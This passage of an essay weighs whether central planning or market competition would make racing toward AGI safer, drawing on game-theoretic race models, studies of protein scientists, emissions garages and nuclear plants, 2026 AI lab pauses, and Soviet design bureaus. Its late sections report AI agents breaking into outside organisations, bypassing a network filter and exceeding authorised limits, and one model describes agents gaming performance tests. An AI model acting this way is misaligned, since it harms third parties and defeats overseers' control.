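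The firms would still compete for the boards' points. Benanav expects large proposals only after firms have explored an idea in practice and shown that it deserves to grow. A team with a working demonstration would therefore have an advantage over one that was still testing, which gives teams a reason to hurry. The boards also wouldn't inspect what firms do with their ordinary budgets, so if dangerous AI became cheap enough, a firm could try it out without any board's approval.

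In the talk *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) compares his proposal to one by the economist Pat Devine, but his relies less on negotiation and more on procedures that still work when people disagree permanently. He would put renewable energy ahead of AI, but recognises that others would want to speed AI up. If they won the elections to the boards, the country would do so. Democratic control would make the decision more legitimate but would not make it cautious, particularly if voters were afraid of another country.

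Socialists have criticised Benanav for keeping too much competition. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov objects that firms would still face "real budget constraints" and the threat of receivership, in which outsiders take over a failing firm. He objects because care and sustainability would become further things to pursue efficiently. He is not arguing about safety, but hard budgets would also affect racing. They would restrain the endless expansion that Kornai described, but bring back some of the fear of failure that makes firms hurry.

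Morozov would prefer many public and cooperative AI projects. For example, a city might run its own models for schools and clinics, or archivists might train one on endangered languages. Such projects would hardly race each other to AGI. But Morozov wants people to discover what AI is for by building it, using it and changing their minds. That approach suits a language archive much better than a system whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

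### What each side would have to show

The critics need to show that rivalry between officials, together with deadlines and hidden warnings, would add about as much danger in a planned economy as rivalry between firms adds in a market economy facing the same foreign rival. It isn't enough to show that planned economies would want AGI or that they have had terrible accidents. The most useful evidence would be cases in which two state bodies cut back on safety to beat each other when no foreign government was pressing them to hurry.

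Defenders of planning have to show that a central planner would use its power to stop a race. Its leaders would have to want to go slowly, and to learn about dangers from people whose careers depended on reporting good news. Democratic planning would be less secretive, but its advocates would need to explain why voters would choose caution while another country was ahead.

The claim that planning would only delay AGI is easier to defend, and some of the critics already accept it. But a director whose bonus depends on test scores would have little reason to spend the extra time on safety research.

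## What mathematical models of a race show

The arguments so far depend on claims about incentives, for example that rivals cut safety to win and that they cut it further when there are more of them. Mathematical models help to identify what makes a race dangerous, and much of that has little to do with who owns the laboratories.

### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

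A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is large, the gaps in skill between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The n teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

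If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing, because the winner's AI succeeds with probability s whichever team wins, and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The team therefore gains ε × se/µ from the cut. But if it wins, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. Since the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, its expected loss is ε/n.

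In equilibrium, the gain from cutting safety equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n and s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, cutting safety never brings a net gain and the risk is zero.

With µ = 1 and enmity (e) at 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60 percent for five.

Extra teams add danger because they make each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. At a given level of safety, a team still gains the same amount by cutting corners whether it has one rival or ten.

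In this model, a single team would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is that they help rivals win. The assumptions almost guarantee this result, so it supports planning, or monopoly, less strongly than it seems to. For example, the model has no deadlines, but a director who must deliver a system by 1 December would have a reason to skip precautions even without rivals.

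### What the teams know

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), or complete safety if that number is above 1, so only the weaker teams take risks. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3.0 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five.

Each team is more reckless in a race of five than in a race of two, taking risks if its capability is below 3 rather than 1.5. But the most capable team wins, and five teams are unlikely all to be weak, so the winner is probably capable enough not to take risks. The exception depends on skill mattering a lot. When skill matters less, with µ at 1 instead of 5, the risk rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

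If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the strongest team always wins. It can be completely safe if its lead over the runner-up is at least e, and it cuts safety in proportion if the lead is smaller. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead, so the risk rises again.

| What each team knows (e = 0.5, µ = 5) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
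| Only its own capability | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 21.9% |

Knowing about rivals' progress makes this race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, firms adjust their speed throughout the race. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a system, it can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

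The two models differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so the same knowledge lets each one threaten to speed up if the other does. This model fits AI development better because developers release new AI systems repeatedly, although the last step to AGI might be more like a single choice.

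The teams in these models also calculate perfectly, unlike real people. Papers such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) report experiments on how people behave in simplified races.

### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI as long as the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

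A firm may join a race that it expects to leave it worse off, because dropping out does not remove the danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm values winning at 50 and a catastrophe at −100. If it stays out, its rival builds AGI alone with a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, so the firm expects to lose 30. If it joins, haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent, but the firm has an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. It then expects to lose 25, so joining is better than staying out. Yet even a firm certain to beat its rival would expect a loss, since a 60 percent chance of gaining 50 doesn't make up for a 40 percent chance of losing 100. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, gave the Harris School of Public Policy much the same explanation for why firms race.

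Firms in this position might welcome a rule that slowed all of them down, because it would relieve them of the pressure to match their rivals. Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development, though they may also be public-spirited.

A cautious public project could also help in some cases, by making its private competitors more careful. A private firm might have a similar effect if it convincingly committed to going slowly, because its competitors would slow down too. The public project would have to stay cautious, though, because if the director of the state laboratory badly wanted to win, the government would only have added another competitor to the race.

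Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one lab. When one lab in his model adopts the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow down, but not to that pace. The risk falls much less than it would if every lab had to follow the same rule.

Gan also tries to separate the two reasons his labs race: the contest for commercial leadership and the hazard externality. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, his starting figure, removing the contest alone closes over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if he removes the externality first, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard also exaggerates the value of winning. On average across the two orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

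These percentages depend on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, because he made the contest strong enough to produce that share. The model still gives some support to the case for planning. Ending competition for customers would reduce the risk even if officials cared no more about the public than executives do, provided that the officials did not compete equally hard for budgets.

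Planners might also be able to slow a race by ordering their institutes to share all their findings with each other. In Gan's model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings immediately, because none can get ahead. But the institutes would have good reason to hold back their best ideas, just as real companies publish late and keep some research private.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

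In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that even a very large danger might not stop a race. His model has two players, each able to deploy AGI. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of the investment, π is the probability that the system is safe, and D is the loss each player would suffer in a catastrophe. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize.

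- The player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The player who follows expects −(1 − π)D.

The follower gets nothing if the AGI is safe and suffers as much as the leader if it isn't. The harm from a catastrophe, D, is therefore the same whether a player leads or follows, so each will deploy first once V is above I/π, however large D is.

A player who cared only about whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until V reached (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A social planner would count the catastrophe once for each player, and so would wait until V reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

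Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1 and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 10. Racing players deploy once AGI is worth 2, although the leader expects a net gain only above 12, and the social planner only above 22. If AGI is worth 8, the leader expects to lose 2, but it deploys because it would expect to lose 5 as a follower. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the leader's threshold would rise to 102 and the planner's to 202, but racing players would still deploy at 2.

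Players who think they are safer than their rivals hurry even more. Suppose each player believes its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls from 2 to zero, so each would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to stop the other from deploying first. This motive is stronger when the catastrophe would be worse. The AI lab leaders Lovely described would be in this situation, since each was convinced that his own team was the most trustworthy.

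Tan's result depends on the assumption that somebody is about to deploy. The follower gains no safety by holding back because the leader deploys at the same moment. If holding back meant that nobody deployed for another year, safety research could continue and the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

A market economy could adopt either of two rules that would change the racing players' payoffs enough to make them wait as long as the social planner. With these figures, one rule would make the leader alone liable for 20 if its AGI was unsafe, and the other would guarantee the loser about 45 percent of the prize. Tan admits that no developer could put up 20, which is twice the cost of global ruin, so liability works better for smaller disasters.

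The players in this model are "sovereign agents", and Tan's main example is the race between the United States and China. The mathematics would be the same for two planned economies.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of racing often assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected than if both did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in this form and then rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Other critics point out that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how likely the players think a catastrophe is.

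Suppose two labs each value winning at 10, losing at −10 and a catastrophe at −90. If neither builds AGI, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of catastrophe is the same whether one lab builds it or both do. This table gives the expected payoff for one lab.

| Chance of catastrophe | The lab's choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
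| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −26 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the lab should build regardless of what its rival does, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, the lab should build only if its rival does. Game theorists call this second case a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they don't trust the other to stay.

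The game changes when the chance of catastrophe is high enough that the expected loss from it equals the expected gain from winning. In this example, that threshold is 10 percent. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, even though fear of losing to China is one of the most common reasons people give for racing.

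In a stag hunt, two labs that trust each other can keep an agreement without the threat of punishment, because neither gains by breaking it. But they can also get stuck in a race. If one lab is going to build, the other does better by building too, and that advantage doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out in the same way in Tan's model, which assumes that the race has already begun and so covers only the case where the rival builds. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. A race model from RAND, an American research organisation, similarly suggests that incentives will favour speed until there are ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the danger.

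Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern when the race unfolds over time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed it. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and if it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. When firms pace themselves, one that gets too far ahead stops and waits, because going further would put its own profits at risk. Faster progress on safety and more patience about profits both make pacing easier.

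The critics are right that a dangerous race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but people act on their own estimates of the danger. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent will build even if the true figure is 20 percent, and once he builds, a more worried rival has a reason to build too. Since optimists are more likely to found AI labs, labs may be less likely to hold back than the stag hunt model suggests.

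A planning authority could solve a stag hunt between two of its institutes by ordering both to hold back and sending inspectors to check. This is an advantage over leaving firms to trust each other, but a regulator with the power to inspect firms would have it too.

### Too much AI or too little

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first. The firm that releases early gains a larger share of the market, which can start a race to the bottom. But an early release also shows whether the technology is safe. If the two systems are similar, each firm may prefer to let the other take the risk, so fewer systems come out early than would be best for the firms together.

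As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from a race to the bottom to releasing early too rarely. When it is riskier still, neither firm releases early, which is what they would choose if they cooperated. In the model, a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, so the model describes a faulty product better than an irreversible catastrophe.

Choi and colleagues also explain how a monopolist differs from a social planner. A monopolist releases its system at the right time for society only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. A company that would bear a tenth of the harm but keep a third of the benefits would release its system too early, even with no competitors. The same reasoning applies to a minister in charge of a country's only AI laboratory. He too would rush if success would make him famous and he would lose only his job in a disaster.

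In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) uses a model without a race to examine whether firms invest too much in AI. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to unauthorised tasks, such as passing a performance test without doing the work the test is supposed to measure. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the greater the chance of a loss that affects everyone. Each investor ignores his own small contribution to that chance, so in an economy with one industry, firms install slightly more AI than a social planner would.

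In an example with two industries, however, firms invest too little in one of them. One industry makes software, the other makes devices, and consumers need both. If the device makers install more AI, they make more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The AI agents in the software industry value their firms' profits as well as their own test scores, so they then put more of their capacity into useful work. This improvement can outweigh the extra diversion in the device industry. A small charge on AI capacity would then raise welfare in one industry and lower it in the other.

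In this example, the market produces the wrong amount of AI, so a well-informed planner could do better. But the planner would have to know which industry needs more AI and which needs less, and an authority that cut AI investment everywhere could make things worse. Market prices in the model also improve safety somewhat by rewarding useful applications of AI. A planned economy that fixed the price of software would lose that effect.

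Pinter considers a single AI system that directs the agents of many firms, and finds that this central control can raise or lower the total amount of diversion. The controller is more exposed to the common loss, which discourages diversion, but diversion also lowers its firms' wage bill.

### Replacing firms with ministries

These models assume benevolent social planners, so it is more useful to ask how real planning would change the number of teams and their enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If two ministries each run a laboratory, the number of teams, n, is 2.

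When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk depends on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e), so fewer teams are not necessarily safer. With µ = 1, three firms with an enmity of 0.5 face a 33 percent risk of disaster, while two state institutes with an enmity of 1 face a 50 percent risk. The firms are safer in this example because their owners have less to fear from losing than the institutes' directors do.

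Foreign developers count as teams too. Suppose that three American firms and one foreign developer have an enmity of 0.5, which gives a risk of 50 percent. If the United States merged its firms into one state laboratory, there would be only two teams and the risk would fall to zero. But the race would now be openly between governments, and if that doubled the enmity to 1, the risk would return to 50 percent. If, at that higher enmity, the United States kept two institutes to check each other, there would be three teams and the risk would be 67 percent.

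The enmities in these examples are invented, and the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, though two American institutes would probably mind each other's success less than a foreign rival's. The examples still show how planning could lower the risk, leave it unchanged or raise it. *Should there be just one western AGI project* also warns that a merger might reduce racing between Western projects less than it first seems.

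The best argument for planning in these models is that an authority can choose its managers' rewards. It could promise the directors of two institutes the same bonus and promotion whichever of them succeeded, which would bring enmity close to zero. In a market economy, firms would need a contract or a law to share the prize this way. But equal rewards give neither director much reason to work hard, and leaders who want results quickly will be tempted to reward the winner. Soviet and Chinese leaders faced this choice in practice with bureaus and provinces.

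## How competition has affected safety in practice

The models in the previous section assume that rivals will give up some safety if it helps them win. In studies of this behaviour, competition seems to have made protein scientists and garages that test cars for pollution less careful, but not nuclear power plants. The behaviour of paid volunteers is harder to interpret. AI companies provided some evidence in 2026, when one weakened a promise to pause and two paused anyway.

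### An experimental race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired volunteers online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 units more that round than a safe one, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

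The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers earned much less but faced no such risk.

Suppose two players always choose safe development in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent. They tie, and each earns 59 units. If one had made a single unsafe choice, she would have won about 110 units with a 7 percent chance of losing them, for an expected value of about 103. Her rival would have earned less than 9. But if both always choose unsafe development, each can expect only 27.

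| Maximum risk of a setback | Players analysed | Average rate of unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both are always safe | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 7 |

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338, who chose unsafe development 58 percent of the time from the second round on. The data did not support either prediction the researchers had made before collecting it: that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players' appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe development.

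Players in the 10 percent group were somewhat less careful, but this may be partly due to who took part. The researchers added that group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups.

The paper's title refers to a pattern the researchers found while exploring the data afterwards. When both players had been safe in the previous round, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development. One extra step behind would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 percent. This result is fragile, because it was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. The estimate also reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again.

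There is better evidence that players responded to each other. A player who would otherwise have had an even chance of making an unsafe choice had about a 65 percent chance if they had just been safe but their rival had not. This is an association, and the rival's last move may not have caused the player's next one, since both depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

Every player had a rival, so without a comparison group of people playing alone, the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from rivalry. One reason to think a lot of it did is that, in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player who was sure of winning would gain 1.4 units from each unsafe choice and lose about 7 in expected earnings, so she should never make one. But some players may have misunderstood the odds or liked the larger payment each round.

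The experiment also differs from AI racing in that a reckless player could ruin only themselves, while an AI catastrophe would harm the losers of the race and everyone outside it.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to measure how competition affects the quality of research. Scientists deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data, regardless of how important anyone thinks the work is.

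Competition is harder to measure than quality, because scientists may rush because they fear a rival who doesn't exist. Hill and Stein expected promising structures to attract more rivals, so they estimated how many citations each structure was likely to receive, using only what scientists would have known at the start, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

Structures at the 90th percentile of promise were about 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to end up in a race between teams. Teams finished the more promising structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

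The gap in quality might exist because promising proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size and complexity of the structures reduced the gap by only about 10 percent, but these adjustments might have missed something. Hill and Stein therefore also looked at publicly funded consortia, whose job was to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. The consortia published papers on only about 20 percent of their structures, compared with over 80 percent for other scientists, so they had less reason to care about being first.

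Consortium scientists spent more time on more promising structures, while other scientists spent less. In both groups, the more promising structures were of lower quality, but the drop was 0.4 standard deviations larger among the other scientists. Hill and Stein treat this difference as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition. They also ran a survey experiment in several sciences, in which researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

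One of Hill and Stein's results is less convincing. In a simple comparison, structures that ended up in a race were hardly any worse than the rest. They reply that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, and that the races that later come to light are a poor measure of that threat. This is reasonable, but it means their conclusion rests on indirect measures of competition.

This study gives some support to the case for planning, because removing the contest for credit made the work more careful without making it slow. Hill and Stein treat the consortia as a reasonable approximation of a social planner, who would care about knowledge and not about who produced it. The consortia typically deposited a structure within months of collecting the data, while other scientists usually took over a year, partly because they were writing papers.

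But many of the scientists who rushed worked at universities and were competing for credit and promotion, so this race could exist even in a country without private companies. The consortia operated in market economies and avoided the race because their funders gave them a different task. A planned economy that rewarded whichever institute published first would probably get the same hasty work.

The damage was also repairable, whereas an AI developer might not get the chance to repair a mistake. Later teams redid many of the poor structures and eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein put the cost of the extra work at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

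### Garages that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can compete for drivers by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the share of cars that passed by between 0.07 and 0.12 percentage points, depending on the adjustments. Since 93 percent of cars passed anyway, garages with one extra rival passed about one more of every hundred cars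 that should have failed.

Some garages test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans. These garages have no customers to lose, and having more garages nearby didn't make them more lenient.

The difference between older and newer cars also points to cheating. Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the car's error codes, which leaves some of its sensors showing as not ready. The rules allowed two such sensors on cars built before 2001 but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised the pass rate for older cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. A small rule change therefore seems to have removed most of the harm from competition without reducing the number of rival garages.

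New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. This is better evidence than the experiment that competitors in a weak position cut corners, but a new garage isn't quite the same as a company that has fallen behind in a race.

Competition explains only part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies of an older test, which estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. One more rival would make little difference to that share. The fixed price may also have increased cheating by leaving garages with fewer honest ways to compete. Planned economies usually fix prices too, although a garage there might have little reason to want more customers.

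### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the reactors that utilities kept, in order to remove the effect of industry-wide trends.

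She found that safety improved at the reactors that changed hands. They had fewer unplanned changes in power, which usually indicate a malfunction, as well as fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator. Workers were also exposed to less radiation. Other economists found that the reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points, so the safety improvements did not come from running them less.

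In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners managed the plants better because shutdowns cost them more. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of profit each day it is shut down. Utilities had less reason to avoid shutdowns because they could often recover their costs through regulated prices. This was a mild form of Kornai's soft budget constraint, and it doesn't seem to have made the utilities more careful in this case.

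The improvement may not be real, though. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered flaws in the data and methods behind this kind of research. Their estimate of the effect on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a comment on their paper in the same journal. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign of the decline in safety that policymakers had feared.

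Hausman's own reservations matter more for AI. Her data cover small incidents, which she assumes become more common when the risk of a disaster rises, but nobody can measure that risk directly. Her explanation also depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She adds that limited liability gives owners too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe, and that the owner of a plant about to close might skip repairs.

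The nuclear companies were also not racing each other. A reactor owner could sell its electricity at the market price however well its competitors did, and it gained nothing by generating it first. The study is therefore good evidence about the profit motive, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a company can win a market by launching a month early.

### Which of these is AI most like?

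Competition did little harm to safety where carelessness quickly cost a company money. A nuclear operator, for example, loses revenue as soon as its reactor stops. By contrast, a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test gains a loyal customer, and the pollution harms other people.

AI companies soon lose customers over ordinary faults, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable while making a catastrophe more likely. AI regulation is also less well established than nuclear regulation, so AI companies have less to fear from inspectors than the reactor owners in Hausman's study did.

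### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its plan for managing risks as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

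This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects safety policy. Economists normally have to infer from a company's behaviour that it is watching its competitors, but here the company made its caution depend on them. The condition resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team that knows it is far enough ahead can be completely safe without losing the race.

Developers may seldom meet the condition. The leading American developers released their November 2026 models within days of each other, so probably none of them had a significant lead, if that means more than a few weeks.

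The obvious defence of Anthropic's policy change is that rivals would press ahead if Anthropic stopped. A developer with no rivals couldn't use this defence, so the argument supports the claim that competition makes pausing harder, even if Anthropic was right to make the change.

Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old pledge once doing so became difficult. Its change to the pledge also doesn't show that a planned economy would do better, since a government could just as easily promise to pause only while it was ahead of another country.

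### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work within months of Anthropic's change. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training, meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

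At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Six months before it stopped this work, the company had dropped its pledge to do so.

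OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked the decision to an agent that got around a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

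A few days later, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

Of these cases, the shelved release is the strongest evidence that competition still leaves companies a choice. The other pauses followed incidents, but OpenAI gave up this launch because of its own test results, even though close rivals were ready to take its customers.

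However, the sacrifice was fairly small. OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than eight weeks after the September pause. We can't tell from the timing alone whether OpenAI had solved the problem by then or felt it couldn't wait any longer.

### Would they have paused for longer without rivals?

The pauses show that companies can stop while competing, but not how competition affected the length of the pauses, because nobody has observed OpenAI or Anthropic without competitors. If OpenAI had been the only developer, it might have stopped for six months instead of two weeks. It might also have stopped for less time, because customers who disliked its safety record would have had no other developer to switch to.

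The incidents also make the pauses hard to interpret. An attack on another company brings bad publicity and may lead to lawsuits or make customers nervous. A business could pause for those reasons alone, much as a reactor owner acts to avoid a shutdown. This caution is useful, but it comes only after something has gone wrong.

The pauses are partly evidence that racing is dangerous if haste caused the incidents. A team in a hurry is more likely to configure a test badly or leave a gap in a network filter. But careful engineers make these mistakes too, and no one has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic would have avoided them with more time.

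The two companies' summer troubles also came close together. Pausing puts a company at less of a disadvantage when a main rival is pausing too, so August 2026 was an easier time to stop than most. A company that found a serious fault just after a rival had overtaken it would be a more informative case. The experiment and the New York garages both give some reason to expect less caution in that situation.

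The Hugging Face attack shows one advantage of having separate companies. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. As an independent business, Hugging Face had no reason to protect OpenAI. If one ministry had run both, the minister could have ordered them to keep quiet, but could also have ordered a much longer pause.

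## Rival bureaus and plan targets in the Soviet Union and Maoist China

The Soviet state owned every rocket factory, so its leaders could have given the whole space programme to one organisation. Instead, they let several design bureaus compete. These were state bodies that designed rockets or spacecraft and worked with the factories that built them. The head of each bureau, the chief designer, needed government decrees to fund his projects, much as the head of a company needs customers.

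Sergei Korolev's bureau launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into orbit in 1961. Mikhail Yangel competed with him to build long-range nuclear missiles, and Vladimir Chelomey wanted to build missiles and spaceships. Valentin Glushko designed many of the engines the others needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* describes Korolev's and Chelomey's teams as equivalents of Western aerospace corporations.

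The United States had a market economy, but its Moon programme was more centralised than the Soviet Union's. In 1958 it put its civilian space projects under one agency, NASA. Private companies competed for NASA's contracts, but NASA chose one plan for reaching the Moon and decided who would build each part. However, the Air Force had its own project for a crewed space station until the government cancelled it in 1969.

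The American and Soviet Moon programmes are reasonably fair to compare, because the two countries were racing each other. But NASA's programme was a single state project, so its success doesn't support leaving such work to the market. The Soviet case shows that rivalry within such a project can persist even when the state plans the whole economy.

### Two programmes for the Moon

In August 1964 Soviet leaders approved two lunar programmes. Chelomey's bureau would send cosmonauts around the Moon, and Korolev's would land one on it. Each had its own rocket and spaceship.

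*Challenge to Apollo* (Siddiqi, 2000), published by NASA, is a history of this rivalry that uses Russian sources that became available after 1988. In 1965 Korolev asked the government to stop all work on Chelomey's rocket and use his own N1 for both missions. This made some technical sense, but it would also have preserved Korolev's monopoly on crewed flights.

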